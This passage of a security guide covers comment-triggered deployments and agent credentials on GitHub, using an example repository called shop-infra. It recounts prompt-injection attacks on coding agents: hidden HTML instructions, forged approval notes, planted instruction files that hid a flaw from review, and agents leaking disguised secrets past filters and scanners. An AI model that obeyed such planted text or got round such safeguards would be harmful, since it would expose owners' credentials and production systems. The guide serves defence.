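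Updating Atlantis fixes these flaws, but by default it still runs commands from any commenter. Advisories don't list this default because they report departures from a program's design, and the default is part of the design. A scanner that compares version numbers with a list of advisories could therefore find no problems in shop-infra while all forty commenters can still change production.

### Mistakes by people and agents

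All the incidents above were deliberate attacks. None involved a coding agent changing production by writing an apply comment, or an authorised engineer applying the wrong plan, but such accidents may still happen.

Attacks on public repositories leave evidence that outsiders can read. Sharma could examine build logs, and anyone could download the malicious npm packages. An accidental apply in a private repository leaves a comment and log entries that only the company can see. If the engineers restore the system within an hour, they have little reason to publish anything. The records also may not show the agent's involvement if it posts with an engineer's token.

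The lack of a public case is slight evidence against agents often causing large outages this way, because companies usually have to explain large outages to customers. It is much weaker evidence about small accidents, such as a deleted test queue or a release that went out a week early.

A team can learn more about its own risk from its pull-request history and a dozen conversations with its engineers than from any of the attacks on public projects. In shop-infra, someone could search the pull requests for every "atlantis apply" comment and pick out those that came from the agent's account and those whose changes a second apply soon reversed. The second group would include ordinary failed changes, so someone would have to ask the engineers what they had meant to do.

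### The incidents compared

| Incident | Trigger | Missing control | Effect | How it was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rspack, December 2024 | Comment, in another project | A check on the commenter; separation from the pull request's code | Stolen maintainer token, then a malicious release | Rspack's team found the release; a later survey traced the cause |
| Cline, February 2026 | Issue | Limits on who could start the agent and on its tools; prompt revocation of the token | Unauthorised release, available for about eight hours | Khan found the weakness; Cline investigated the release |
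| Akri, February 2026 | Comment, "/version minor" | A check on the commenter; separation from the pull request's code | Attacker's script ran; no reported loss | Researchers investigated hackerbot-claw |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Comment, "/format" | Safe handling of the branch name | Attacker's code probably ran; no reported loss | Researchers investigated hackerbot-claw |
| Datadog, February 2026 | Comment, "/sync-metadata" | A check on the commenter; safe handling of file names | Attacker pushed a branch and a harmless commit | Datadog's automated code review raised an alert |
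| Ambient Code, February 2026 | Pull request, then a comment, "@claude" | A check on who could start the agent; protection of its instruction file | None; Claude refused | Claude's review warned the maintainers |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Pull request | Separation of secrets from a stranger's code | Repository taken over and releases deleted; a malicious release followed in March | Users noticed the missing repository; maintainers studied the audit logs |
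| openapi-react-query-codegen, August 2026 | Comment, "npm publish" | A check on the commenter; separation of publishing rights from a stranger's code | Ten malicious releases | Security companies reported the releases; the maintainer confirmed the cause |

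## Deciding whose comments count

The "npm publish" attack and some of hackerbot-claw's succeeded because the workflows didn't check who had commented. Adding a check is easy, but a team also has to decide who should pass it. There are five common choices, from loosest to strictest:

| Whose comments count | Who that is in shop-infra | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can comment | 40 people and the coding agent | Everyone can deploy |
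| Members of the organisation | The 40, except any outside contractors | Includes support staff and designers who can only read the code |
| People with Write access | 12 people | Nine more than company policy allows |
| A named team | The 3 deployers | Whoever manages the team can add people to it |
| Named people for a named environment | The 3 deployers for production, perhaps all 12 for staging | Someone has to keep several lists up to date |

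Write access is a sensible minimum for starting the agent, because people who have it can already change the code themselves. For production, shop-infra needs to limit whose comments count to a named team or named people.

### What the label on a comment proves

When someone comments, GitHub sends the workflow an `author_association` label that describes the commenter. The workflow can read this label without another request, but the label doesn't show whether the commenter has write access. GitHub defines `MEMBER` as a member of the organisation that owns the repository, `COLLABORATOR` as someone invited to collaborate, and `CONTRIBUTOR` as someone who has committed to the repository before. A designer who can only read shop-infra can therefore have the same `MEMBER` label as Priya.

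The label can also make a workflow refuse people it should accept. In NVIDIA's cuda-python project, GitHub labelled four people `MEMBER` when an engineer looked them up, but the events that had started the workflow carried other labels. The engineer suspected caching or timing but couldn't find the exact cause. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports that GitHub also labels members as contributors if they keep their membership private.

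Datadog lets only the organisation's members and owners use "/sync-metadata". That rule keeps strangers from copying documentation, but it would be too loose for a command that deploys.

### Looking up the current permission

A live permission check sends the commenter's username to GitHub while the workflow is running, and GitHub returns that person's current permission on the repository. VOVELEE (2025) quotes GitHub's reference page, which lists `admin`, `write`, `read` and `none` as the possible values. The Maintain role counts as `write`, and Triage, the role between Read and Write, counts as `read`. A separate field, `role_name`, gives the exact role.

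Three other checks look similar but don't prove write access:

- **Accepting `read`.** GitHub reports `read` for any user of a public repository, so rwgk (2026) stopped trusting that answer in a check of this kind. Only `write` and `admin` should pass.
- **Checking whether someone is a collaborator.** GitHub's list of collaborators includes organisation members whose only access comes from the organisation's default permissions, which may be Read.
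- **Checking whether someone belongs to the organisation.** This has the same weakness as the `MEMBER` label, and the lookup may fail altogether. Daugherty, in *chore*, describes a maintainers' override that never worked because GitHub always refused this lookup to the workflow's token. He replaced it with a live permission check.

### The rule in a workflow and in Atlantis

If shop-infra had a workflow that deployed when someone commented "/deploy production", it could start like this (the usernames are invented):

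```yaml
on:
  issue_comment:
    types: [created]
jobs:
  deploy:
    if: >-
      github.event.issue.pull_request &&
      github.event.comment.body == '/deploy production' &&
      github.event.comment.user.type == 'User' &&
      contains(fromJSON('["priya-shop", "tomas-shop", "lena-shop"]'),
      github.triggering_actor)
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Check current permission
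        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          WHO: ${{ github.triggering_actor }}
        run: |
          permission=$(gh api \
            "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/collaborators/$WHO/permission" \
            --jq .permission)
          case "$permission" in admin|write) ;; *) exit 1 ;; esac
      # deployment steps follow here
```

The workflow responds only to new comments, because otherwise an engineer with Write access could edit a deployer's old comment into a command. The command must also be the whole comment, so "Please don't run /deploy production yet" does nothing.

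`github.triggering_actor` is the account that started the current run, so if an engineer re-runs a deployer's old job, the condition tests the engineer's name. The permission check is in the same job as the deployment so that nobody can re-run the deployment without also running the check.

The workflow already lists three names, but the live check stops the deployment if that list is out of date. A deployer might lose her access while her name stays on the list, or change her username and leave the old one for a stranger to register.

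The team should run the lookup once with the workflow's own token before relying on it. jvt.me's *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?* (2025) shows GitHub refusing the request when it comes from a user without push access. If GitHub also refused the workflow's token, the job would stop without deploying.

A pull request can't change the list for its own deployment, because GitHub runs the default branch's version of this workflow. But anyone who can merge a change to the workflow file can add a name to the list, so changes to that file need a deployer's review.

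In Atlantis, the equivalent rule is a server setting:

```
--gh-team-allowlist="shop-engineers:plan, shop-engineers:policy_check, shop-engineers:unlock, prod-deployers:apply"
```

Here `shop-engineers` contains the twelve people with Write access, and `prod-deployers` contains three of them. According to Atlantis, its recent versions require the team's slug, the form of its name used in web addresses. Members of a child team inherit the parent team's commands, so creating a team under `prod-deployers` gives its members the right to deploy, even if nobody intended that.

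The `policy_check` entry is easy to forget. Without it, plans requested by comment skip the policy checks, although automatic plans still run them. Atlantis has a similar setting for GitLab groups, but it silently ignores any group it can't access.

### Different people for different environments

Atlantis can also run a script that decides who may use each command. In the documentation's example, only members of `prod-deployers` can apply the "prod" project, while anyone can apply the others. If this script is configured, Atlantis ignores the team allowlist, so the script has to cover every command.

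The example script identifies production by the project's name. A repository can set that name in `atlantis.yaml`, which Atlantis reads from the pull request's branch, so an author seems able to avoid the rule by renaming the production project. The script also allows anything it doesn't recognise, but refusing would be safer.

Running separate servers for staging and production is a stronger option. Atlantis lets each server have its own command word, such as "atlantis-dev" or "atlantis-prod", and its own allowlist. If the staging server has no production credentials, renaming a project won't give the server any. Until shop-infra has two servers, it should limit every apply to the three deployers.

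Terrateam can let different roles, teams and people use different commands. In an example from its documentation, people with the Write role can plan, people with the Maintain role can apply, and only one team can use the "apply-force" command, which bypasses the apply requirements.

### Bots need their own rule

Claude Code Action normally rejects requests from people without write access, but for a time its check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]". The Hacker News (2026) explains that the action treated such accounts as trusted apps installed by administrators. But anyone can register a GitHub App, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in someone else's public repository. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the request came from a human.

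RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found the flaw and reported it in January 2026. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic fixed it within four days, and advises using version 1.0.94 or later. According to Anthropic's documentation, the action refuses bots by default. A team can allow particular bots by name, but allowing all bots in a public repository could again let a stranger's app start the agent.

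A team should allow a bot by its exact name and only for the commands it needs. Even an exact name can be too broad, because trusting `github-actions[bot]` for one workflow means trusting every workflow that uses the repository token.

Shop-infra should ignore every production deploy command that an agent posts, even if a deployer told the agent to post it. A deployer can type "atlantis apply" herself in a few seconds, and her own comment is evidence that she wanted the change. An exception may be reasonable for a preview environment with no production data or credentials. The team should also ignore agents' comments that call other agents, so that two agents can't keep starting each other.

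These rules work only if the agent has its own identity. The workflow's `user.type` condition excludes accounts that GitHub labels as bots. If a company creates an ordinary user account for its agent instead, the list of names excludes that account. Neither condition stops an agent that posts with Priya's token, so nobody should give the agent a person's token.

### Starting the agent and deploying

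Twelve people in shop-infra can start the agent, but only three should be able to deploy. All twelve would pass a check for Write access, so that check can control who starts the agent, but deployment needs the team allowlist.

The commands for starting the agent and for deploying should also have different wording, because the three deployers are allowed to do both. If one of them writes "@claude fix this and get it live", the comment should start the agent but not count as a deploy command. The example workflow ensures this by accepting a deploy command only when it is the whole comment.

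Some products have a setting that restricts who can start the agent. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, `roles: [admin, maintainer]` is stricter than the default, while `roles: all` lets any logged-in user start an agent in a public repository. Wang and colleagues found such a setting in only 21 of 1,033 AI-related actions, so a team will often have to add its own check to the workflow.

Keeping outsiders from starting an agent makes it less useful, especially in public projects, where outsiders report many of the bugs. An agent that labels new issues is of little use if it ignores their reports. First-time contributors also have to wait for a maintainer before an agent reviews their code. In shop-infra, a support worker couldn't ask the agent whether a customer's problem was already known.

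A public project can let outsiders start an agent that can do very little. Nakibly and Babo point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that an agent that labels issues has to read them and add labels, but doesn't need to push code or merge pull requests. Shop-infra could similarly give its support staff a separate agent that only answers questions, but this agent's comments must not count as deploy commands.

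### An authorised request can carry someone else's text

When Priya writes "@claude fix the failing plan", she passes every check. But the agent's prompt may also include text from people who aren't allowed to start the agent, a pattern Microsoft found across vendors. Checking who started the agent therefore doesn't ensure that it will follow only that person's instructions.

One remedy is to check who wrote each piece of text as well as who made the request, as Copilot cloud agent does with comments. GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets agents read GitHub, has a "lockdown mode" that similarly filters issues and pull requests in public repositories. In *Fix lockdown mode permission check*, kerobbi (2026) proposed adding `github-actions[bot]` to the mode's trusted bots. That is convenient, but a workflow can copy a stranger's words into its own comment, where they would appear under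 a trusted name.

The timing of the permission check also matters. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that one version of the action tied this check and its cutoff for new comments to different events, so text added after the check could reach the agent.

### Hidden text and forged approvals

An agent may also read text that people don't see, such as HTML comments. In a November 2026 census, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They found 2,281 cases in 435 repositories.

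Only 43 of these were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks targeted a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields. The attackers had apparently read the project's workflow. Another 374 cases steered what an agent wrote, such as the language of a review, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves.

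The remaining 1,519 were projects' notes to their own agents. This use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 cases per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Forty-seven of the notes, from ten projects, recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Any commenter could forge such a note if the program reading it doesn't check the author.

An attacker has already tried something close to this in a Microsoft repository. They hid a fake internal note in an issue, claiming the issue had passed review and telling the project's agent to let it through. The note didn't copy the format of the project's own notes, and Nakibly and Babo found no attack that did.

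They recommend accepting a note only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts, and suggest checking the author's association or whether the author is on an allowlist. The allowlist is better because the `MEMBER` label is unreliable. It still isn't enough for approvals, because people with Write access can edit the bot's comments.

To grant permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. A label stays on the pull request when someone pushes new code, so in shop-infra a status attached to a particular commit would be safer, as long as the agent can't set it.

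### How often the attacks worked in replay

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks on five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could request tools such as a shell, but these were imitations that ran nothing. Every model received each item twice, once as written and once without its HTML comments.

Only gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed any of the attacks. It carried out eight of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight forged verdicts, a higher rate than for attempts to steal secrets (four of 19). This matters because teams often choose small models for agents that run on every new issue.

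No attack succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Claude Code Action already strips HTML comments and invisible characters, though Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around the filter. Stripping also removes the project's own hidden notes, and it doesn't stop attacks written in visible text.

The results for the other four models are encouraging but limited. Each model gave one response per attack, so the replay doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept trying or the agent worked through several steps. The researchers also used their own approximations of the projects' prompts.

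For forged approvals, the census's largest gap is that it didn't cover whether the programs reading the 47 notes check who wrote them. We therefore don't know how many of those approvals an outsider could forge. The census also provides little evidence about attacks in comments. It found none, but its comments came from an archive that, in August 2026, held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues.

### What changes in shop-infra

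Suppose the team sets the Atlantis allowlist and gives the agent only comments by people with Write access.

| What someone can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order an apply with a comment | 40 people and the agent | 3 people |
| Request a plan with a comment | 40 people and the agent | 12 people |
| Start the agent | 12 people | 12 people |
| Influence the agent with a comment | 40 people | 12 people, plus anyone whose text they paste |
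| Change production by any route | 44 identities | 16 identities |

The 16 identities are the twelve people with Write access, `github-actions[bot]` and three machine credentials. Comment rules alone can't enforce the company's policy that only three people may deploy, because the other nine engineers can still merge or push code that runs during a plan.

The team should test the rules in a copy of the repository that includes the example workflow and one harmless resource to change, but no production credentials. Someone should check whether the resource changed, because a refusal message isn't enough evidence that it didn't.

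| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A person with Read access comments "atlantis apply" | No change |
| An engineer who isn't a deployer comments "atlantis apply" | No change |
| The agent posts "atlantis apply" from its usual workflow with its usual token | No change |
| An engineer edits a deployer's old comment into "/deploy production" | No deployment |
| An engineer re-runs a deployer's earlier deployment | No deployment |
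| A deployer quotes "/deploy production" in a longer comment | No deployment |
| An administrator removes a deployer from `prod-deployers`, and she comments "atlantis apply" | No change |
| A person with Read access posts a copy of a hidden approval note, if the project uses any | The program ignores it |
| A current deployer comments "atlantis apply" on an approved pull request | The resource changes |

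The last test is needed because a broken check can also refuse everyone. The harmless "atlantis version" comment can't replace these tests, because the allowlist grants each command separately, and an account that can't run "version" might still be able to run "apply".

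## Keeping deployment credentials away from the agent

Atlantis in shop-infra now ignores the agent's deploy comments, but the agent still holds a cloud key that it could use to delete the orders queue without commenting. The team should assume that the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing, because an attacker misled it or Priya worded a request badly, and should set up the agent's job so that even a completely misled agent can't deploy.

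According to *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub also designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an agent's workflow should have at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Shop-infra's agent has all three. It has to read pull requests, and it's of little use if it can't propose changes, so the team should remove its access to secrets.

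### What the agent's job should hold

The agent's job in shop-infra could begin like this:

```yaml
jobs:
  agent:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
```

The `permissions` lines let the repository token read code and pull requests. GitHub withholds every permission not listed, so the agent can't use this token to push, merge or comment. The last line stops `actions/checkout`, the standard step that copies the repository to the runner, from leaving the token in the copy's Git settings, where the agent's tools may be able to read it.

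The team also has to delete the cloud key from the job's secrets and check that the job has no other credential it could deploy with. If the runner is a virtual machine in the company's own cloud account, the provider may give every program on it the machine's permissions, even if the workflow file mentions no secret. The production workflow also shouldn't load cached files that the agent's job can write, since that was the weakness in Cline's nightly releases.

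The agent's program still needs a key to call its language model. A thief could use that key to run up a bill but not to deploy, so the cloud key should be removed first.

### Why it isn't enough to hide the secret

Vendors have tried to leave secrets on the runner and stop the agent from revealing them. Researchers got past these protections repeatedly in 2026.

In April, security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed "Comment and Control", a method that made three agents publish credentials on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that each agent had secrets and powerful tools in the same environment where it processed strangers' text. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Copilot had extra protections that hid secrets from shell commands,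 scanned for leaked keys and limited network access. But the program that started the shell still held the secrets, and the agent could disguise them and send them out through an ordinary push. For this attack, a person had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the other two agents started automatically.

Microsoft found a similar flaw in Claude Code Action, where the protection covered the shell but not the file-reading tool. Two other safeguards failed in the same test. The researchers worded the request so that the model didn't refuse it, and had the agent alter the key before printing it so that GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise it.

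Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the vendors' own repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, published in July, he blames decisions that each looked safe on their own. One part of the program approved a command because it only read data, and another published the output because that was the default. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists the three vendors' responses, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) details Google's.

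| Disclosure and product | What the product wrongly trusted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title, which it placed among the agent's instructions | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool and paid $100 |
| Comment and Control, Gemini CLI Action | Text in an issue and its comments | Added warnings to the agent's instructions and paid $1,337 |
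| Comment and Control, Copilot agent | A filter that hid secrets only from the shell | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |
| Microsoft, Claude Code Action | A file-reading tool outside the shell's sandbox | Blocked access to certain sensitive files, six days after the report |
| Novee, Claude Code Action | The output of an approved command | Issued several patches and paid for each round of findings |
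| Novee, Gemini CLI | The settings in any folder it ran in, and a list of permitted commands that one mode ignored | Now requires explicit trust in the folder and enforces the list |
| Novee, Codex | An instruction file that an earlier stage could change | Separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted |

Most of these fixes block a particular route to the secret but leave the secret on the runner. Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Meged said he learned from each patch where to look next, and that in the last round he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had covered. His company sells automated security testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but OSV's record of Google's advisory describes the same misplaced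 trust.

A team that uses Gemini CLI should check its version, because the fix arrived in 0.39.1 and a workflow pinned to an older version won't receive it. Google also warns that some workflows may fail silently after the update until someone corrects their list of permitted commands.

SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. None of these disclosures involved a deployment, but a deployment credential on one of these runners would have been exposed in much the same way as the vendors' keys.

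### What GitInject tested

Isbarov and colleagues tested such attacks in real workflows using GitInject, a program they released in June 2026 and have since revised. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs an agent's workflow, submits the attack and checks what changed. They tested eleven attack scenarios in five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

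Not every attack applied to every workflow, so the researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, running each five times with each model they chose for it. Fifteen combinations worked with at least one model, and every provider was open to at least one serious attack. For a given model, an attack either worked all five times or never.

These results come from automation that runs the agent without prior human approval. The researchers also changed the trigger of Google's workflow to one that gives the workflow access to secrets when a stranger submits a pull request. Google documents this option with a warning. Five runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely, and an attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts.

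#### Instruction files from an unmerged branch

The most serious attacks used instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which can come from the unreviewed pull request. The agent's program loads these files before the review starts and treats them as guidance from the repository's owner.

In one test, a pull request added a security module with a flaw, along with a `CLAUDE.md` file saying that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude didn't report the flaw. When the researchers submitted the same module without the file, Claude found the flaw.

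Six of the nine models refused every instruction placed in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed instructions in a file. When the researchers reworded two of the attacks ten times each, all twenty versions worked when placed in the file and none worked in the pull request's description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed them, so a team can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

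A workflow started by a comment begins with the main branch's files, so shop-infra is exposed to this attack only if the workflow then fetches the pull request's branch. An agent must fetch that branch to repair Priya's code, so the workflow should take only the code under repair from it and take the instruction files from the main branch.

#### Why simulators missed the attacks

Researchers often test agents in simulators, which imitate tools such as a shell instead of running them. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs of the same 69 tests, each combining one attack, one model and one task. In the live runs, the attack worked in 14 of the 69 tests.

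| Simulator | Working attacks it found | Working attacks it missed | False alarms | Agreement with the live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks because their imitation runners lacked things that a real runner contains, such as the token that `actions/checkout` leaves behind. If a misled agent looked for that token, the simulated shell returned nothing, and the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also raised false alarms because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks on a real runner.

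InjecAgent and ToolEmu found no successful attacks, but they agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo did because most of the attacks failed in those runs. A high accuracy figure for a security test can therefore be meaningless. The simulators weren't designed for this kind of workflow, and adding realistic runner contents would probably improve their results.

In the experiment that came closest to an unwanted deployment, an agent that repaired failing builds read an error message containing deployment instructions. In all five runs, it moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit, so anyone who used that tag would have received the new code. The attack worked from the repository owner's account but not from an outsider's fork, because GitHub didn't supply the information the workflow needed to start. The researchers left this experiment out of their main results because they were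 studying outsiders. It still matters for shop-infra, where twelve people can push a branch.

#### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues measured each countermeasure against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked | Tasks the agent could still do | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Nothing |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Nothing |
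| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Tasks that need a shell |
| Removing Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Review of documentation |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Automatic review for outsiders |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Automatic merging |
| The first three measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Shell tasks and review of documentation |
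| Those three, and only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | All of the above except automatic merging |

Every repository that uses `actions/checkout` should consider the first measure, since it had no downside in these tests. The perfect score for trusted authors is less impressive than it looks, because all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list. In shop-infra, an attacker using an engineer's stolen account would be on that list.

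Letting the agent advise but not merge is one of the most valuable protections against accidental deployment. The agent may still give bad advice, but it can't cause a release by merging. The measure appears useless in the table because the researchers counted an attack as successful if it stole a credential or corrupted a review.

### Separate roles for plan and apply

Without a cloud key, the agent can't run `terraform plan` to test its repairs, but it can read the result of a plan that another program ran. shop-infra can therefore run the plan in a separate workflow job.

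This job would use a cloud role (a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily) that can read the infrastructure but not change it. It would post the plan in the pull request, where both Priya and the agent could read it. Terraform normally locks its record of the infrastructure during a plan, so the team must either let the role write the lock or turn off locking for these plans.

The read-only role is still a risk because Terraform state can contain passwords. Hostile code in a pull request could read them during the plan and use them elsewhere. The team should keep production passwords out of the state where it can, and let the role read only what the plan needs.

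Atlantis would keep the role that can change production, but it should no longer plan unreviewed code. Shop-infra can turn off automatic plans and remove `shop-engineers:plan` from the allowlist, so that only the three deployers can start a plan on that server. A deployer would read the code and the first plan, comment "atlantis plan", then check the new plan and apply it. This adds a command and a few minutes, but the hijacked contractor's code from the earlier example would no longer reach the production credentials before anyone had read it.

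### Short-lived credentials and a sample trust policy

Shop-infra's production workflow uses a stored key to release the shop's software. The team can replace the key with short-lived credentials that the cloud provider issues for one job. GitHub uses the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard to give the job a signed identity token that describes where the job came from. The provider checks the token against a trust policy, which states who may use a role.

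This policy for Amazon's cloud, AWS, has invented account and repository numbers:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-shop@1234567/shop-infra@7654321:environment:production",
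        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` names the version of Amazon's policy language. It isn't the date of this policy, and the team shouldn't update it.
- `Statement` contains the rules. There is only one here.
- `Effect` says that the rule allows something. AWS refuses any outside request that no rule allows.
- `Action` lets the holder of an accepted identity token exchange it for the role's temporary credentials.
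- `Principal` says whose identity tokens the rule accepts. Here they must come from GitHub Actions, which the company has registered as an identity provider in its AWS account.
- `Condition` and `StringEquals` require both of the next two values to match exactly.
- `sub`, the subject, says which job is asking. The policy accepts only jobs from shop-infra that use the environment named "production".
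- `aud`, the audience, says which service the token is for. By default it is the web address of the repository's owner, according to GitHub, so the workflow has to request a token for AWS.

An environment on GitHub is a named deployment target with its own rules and secrets. The numbers after the "@" signs are permanent IDs for the owner and the repository. GitHub (2026) added them to the default subject for new repositories because someone could otherwise take over an abandoned name and receive tokens that matched the old policy. Older repositories may still use names alone, so the team should check the format before copying the policy.

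Classmethod, a cloud consultancy, shows that a subject can also include a branch name, or indicate only that the job came from a pull request. A policy that names the main branch could let in shop-infra's agent, because workflows started by comments run from the default branch. The agent's job would then have the same subject as a release started by a merge. A policy that names the environment instead avoids this, as long as the agent's job doesn't use that environment.

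Naming the environment creates another gap, because the token's subject then no longer includes the branch, as Mechanical Rock's *Bypassing Github branch protection with Environments* (2023) points out. Any of shop-infra's twelve engineers could push a new branch with a workflow that uses "production", and AWS would accept the workflow's token. GitHub recommends protection rules on the environment, such as a limit on which branches can deploy to it. Shop-infra should allow only the main branch, so that nobody can use the role from an unmerged workflow.

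The trust policy controls who can use the role, and a separate permissions policy controls what it can do. The production workflow only releases software, so its role shouldn't be able to delete queues. The read-only planning role needs a third policy, whose subject would end in `pull_request`.

Atlantis can't use GitHub's identity tokens in this way because it runs on its own server. AWS can give that server short-lived credentials too, but any program on the server may be able to use them.

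Short-lived credentials didn't stop the "npm publish" attack, because the stranger's code ran in a job that could request them. The agent's job should therefore not have GitHub's `id-token: write` permission, which lets a job request identity tokens. If the agent's software needs that permission for another purpose, only the trust policy can stop the job from exchanging its identity token for deployment credentials.

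### Limited network access

A firewall can stop an agent from using a credential it finds unexpectedly. If shop-infra's agent can reach only GitHub, its language model and the sites that supply its software packages, it can't send a deletion request to AWS.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner, and sends its web traffic through a program that checks each address against a list. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, strict mode requires explicit network settings and rejects wildcards, which would allow whole groups of addresses.

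A firewall is less reliable at keeping secrets in. The Comment and Control attacks sent credentials out through GitHub, which a coding agent usually has to reach. SC Media reports that in one of Novee's attacks, the agent sent data out by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A firewall on the agent's runner also has no effect on code that the agent writes and another machine runs.

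### A second job that carries out the agent's proposals

An agent with a read-only token can't post its answer or open a pull request, so another job has to do this for it. GitHub Agentic Workflows handles each request in four stages:

1. The agent works with read-only access. It writes down the changes it wants, such as a comment or a new pull request, but can't make them.
2. Fixed rules check the list. They reject types of change that the team hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.
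3. A second language model looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It has no write access.
4. If the checks pass, a separate job with the necessary permissions makes the changes.

GitHub keeps even the key for the agent's language model outside the agent's container, in a separate container that passes the agent's requests to the model. Code in the agent's container may still be able to make requests through the separate container, but it can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

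Shop-infra could move its agent to this system and keep using Claude. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, pull requests that the system creates don't start automated tests by default, so the team would have to configure those tests separately.

The second language model is the weakest of these checks. It reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and by default it uses the same AI system as the agent, so the same trick could fool both. The fixed rules and separate permissions don't depend on a model's judgement.

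A permitted change, such as a comment, can also cause harm. None of the standard checks that GitHub describes looks for commands to other programs, so the second job might post "atlantis apply" for the agent. Shop-infra's allowlist would reject that command. As a further precaution, the job could start every comment with "Reply from the coding agent:", because Atlantis recognises a command only at the beginning of a comment.

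Teams can also add their own types of change. GitHub Next's documentation from December 2025 gives the example of a deployment job that the agent can call as a tool, with an option to force the deployment. That agent never holds the deployment credential, but it can still deploy. Meged's advice to Help Net Security applies here: teams should trace where the agent's output goes next and check whether the program that receives it has more power than the agent.

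The agent's read access should be limited too. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on an Agentic Workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recounts that text in a public issue could steer the agent. Shop-infra's agent should be able to read only shop-infra.

Permission settings can't ensure that a proposed change is good. In a copy of a documentation project, Microsoft's researchers saw someone persuade an agent to add hidden malicious code to a page and open a pull request. The agent used only tools its owner had given it. A similar change in shop-infra would reach production if someone merged it without noticing the code.

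### Shop-infra's credentials before and after

| Where the credential is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | Cloud key that can change infrastructure; token that can comment, push and merge | No cloud credential; read-only token |
| Job that carries out the agent's proposals | No such job | Token that can comment and open pull requests |
| Job that plans unreviewed code | No such job; Atlantis did this with its production account | Role that can only read |
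| Atlantis server | Production account, within reach of code in any engineer's pull request | Role for production; only deployers can start a plan or an apply |
| Production workflow | Stored key | Short-lived role for the "production" environment |
| Preview workflow | Stored key for the test environment | Short-lived role in a separate test account |

Under the comment rules, 16 identities could still change production. This setup reduces that to 14: the 12 people who can merge, Atlantis' role and the production workflow's role. It removes the agent's key, and it also removes `github-actions[bot]` as long as no workflow uses that bot's token to merge. The job that opens pull requests needs a token that could also merge them, so the team has to keep the agent from changing that job's steps.

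### Testing that the agent's job can't apply

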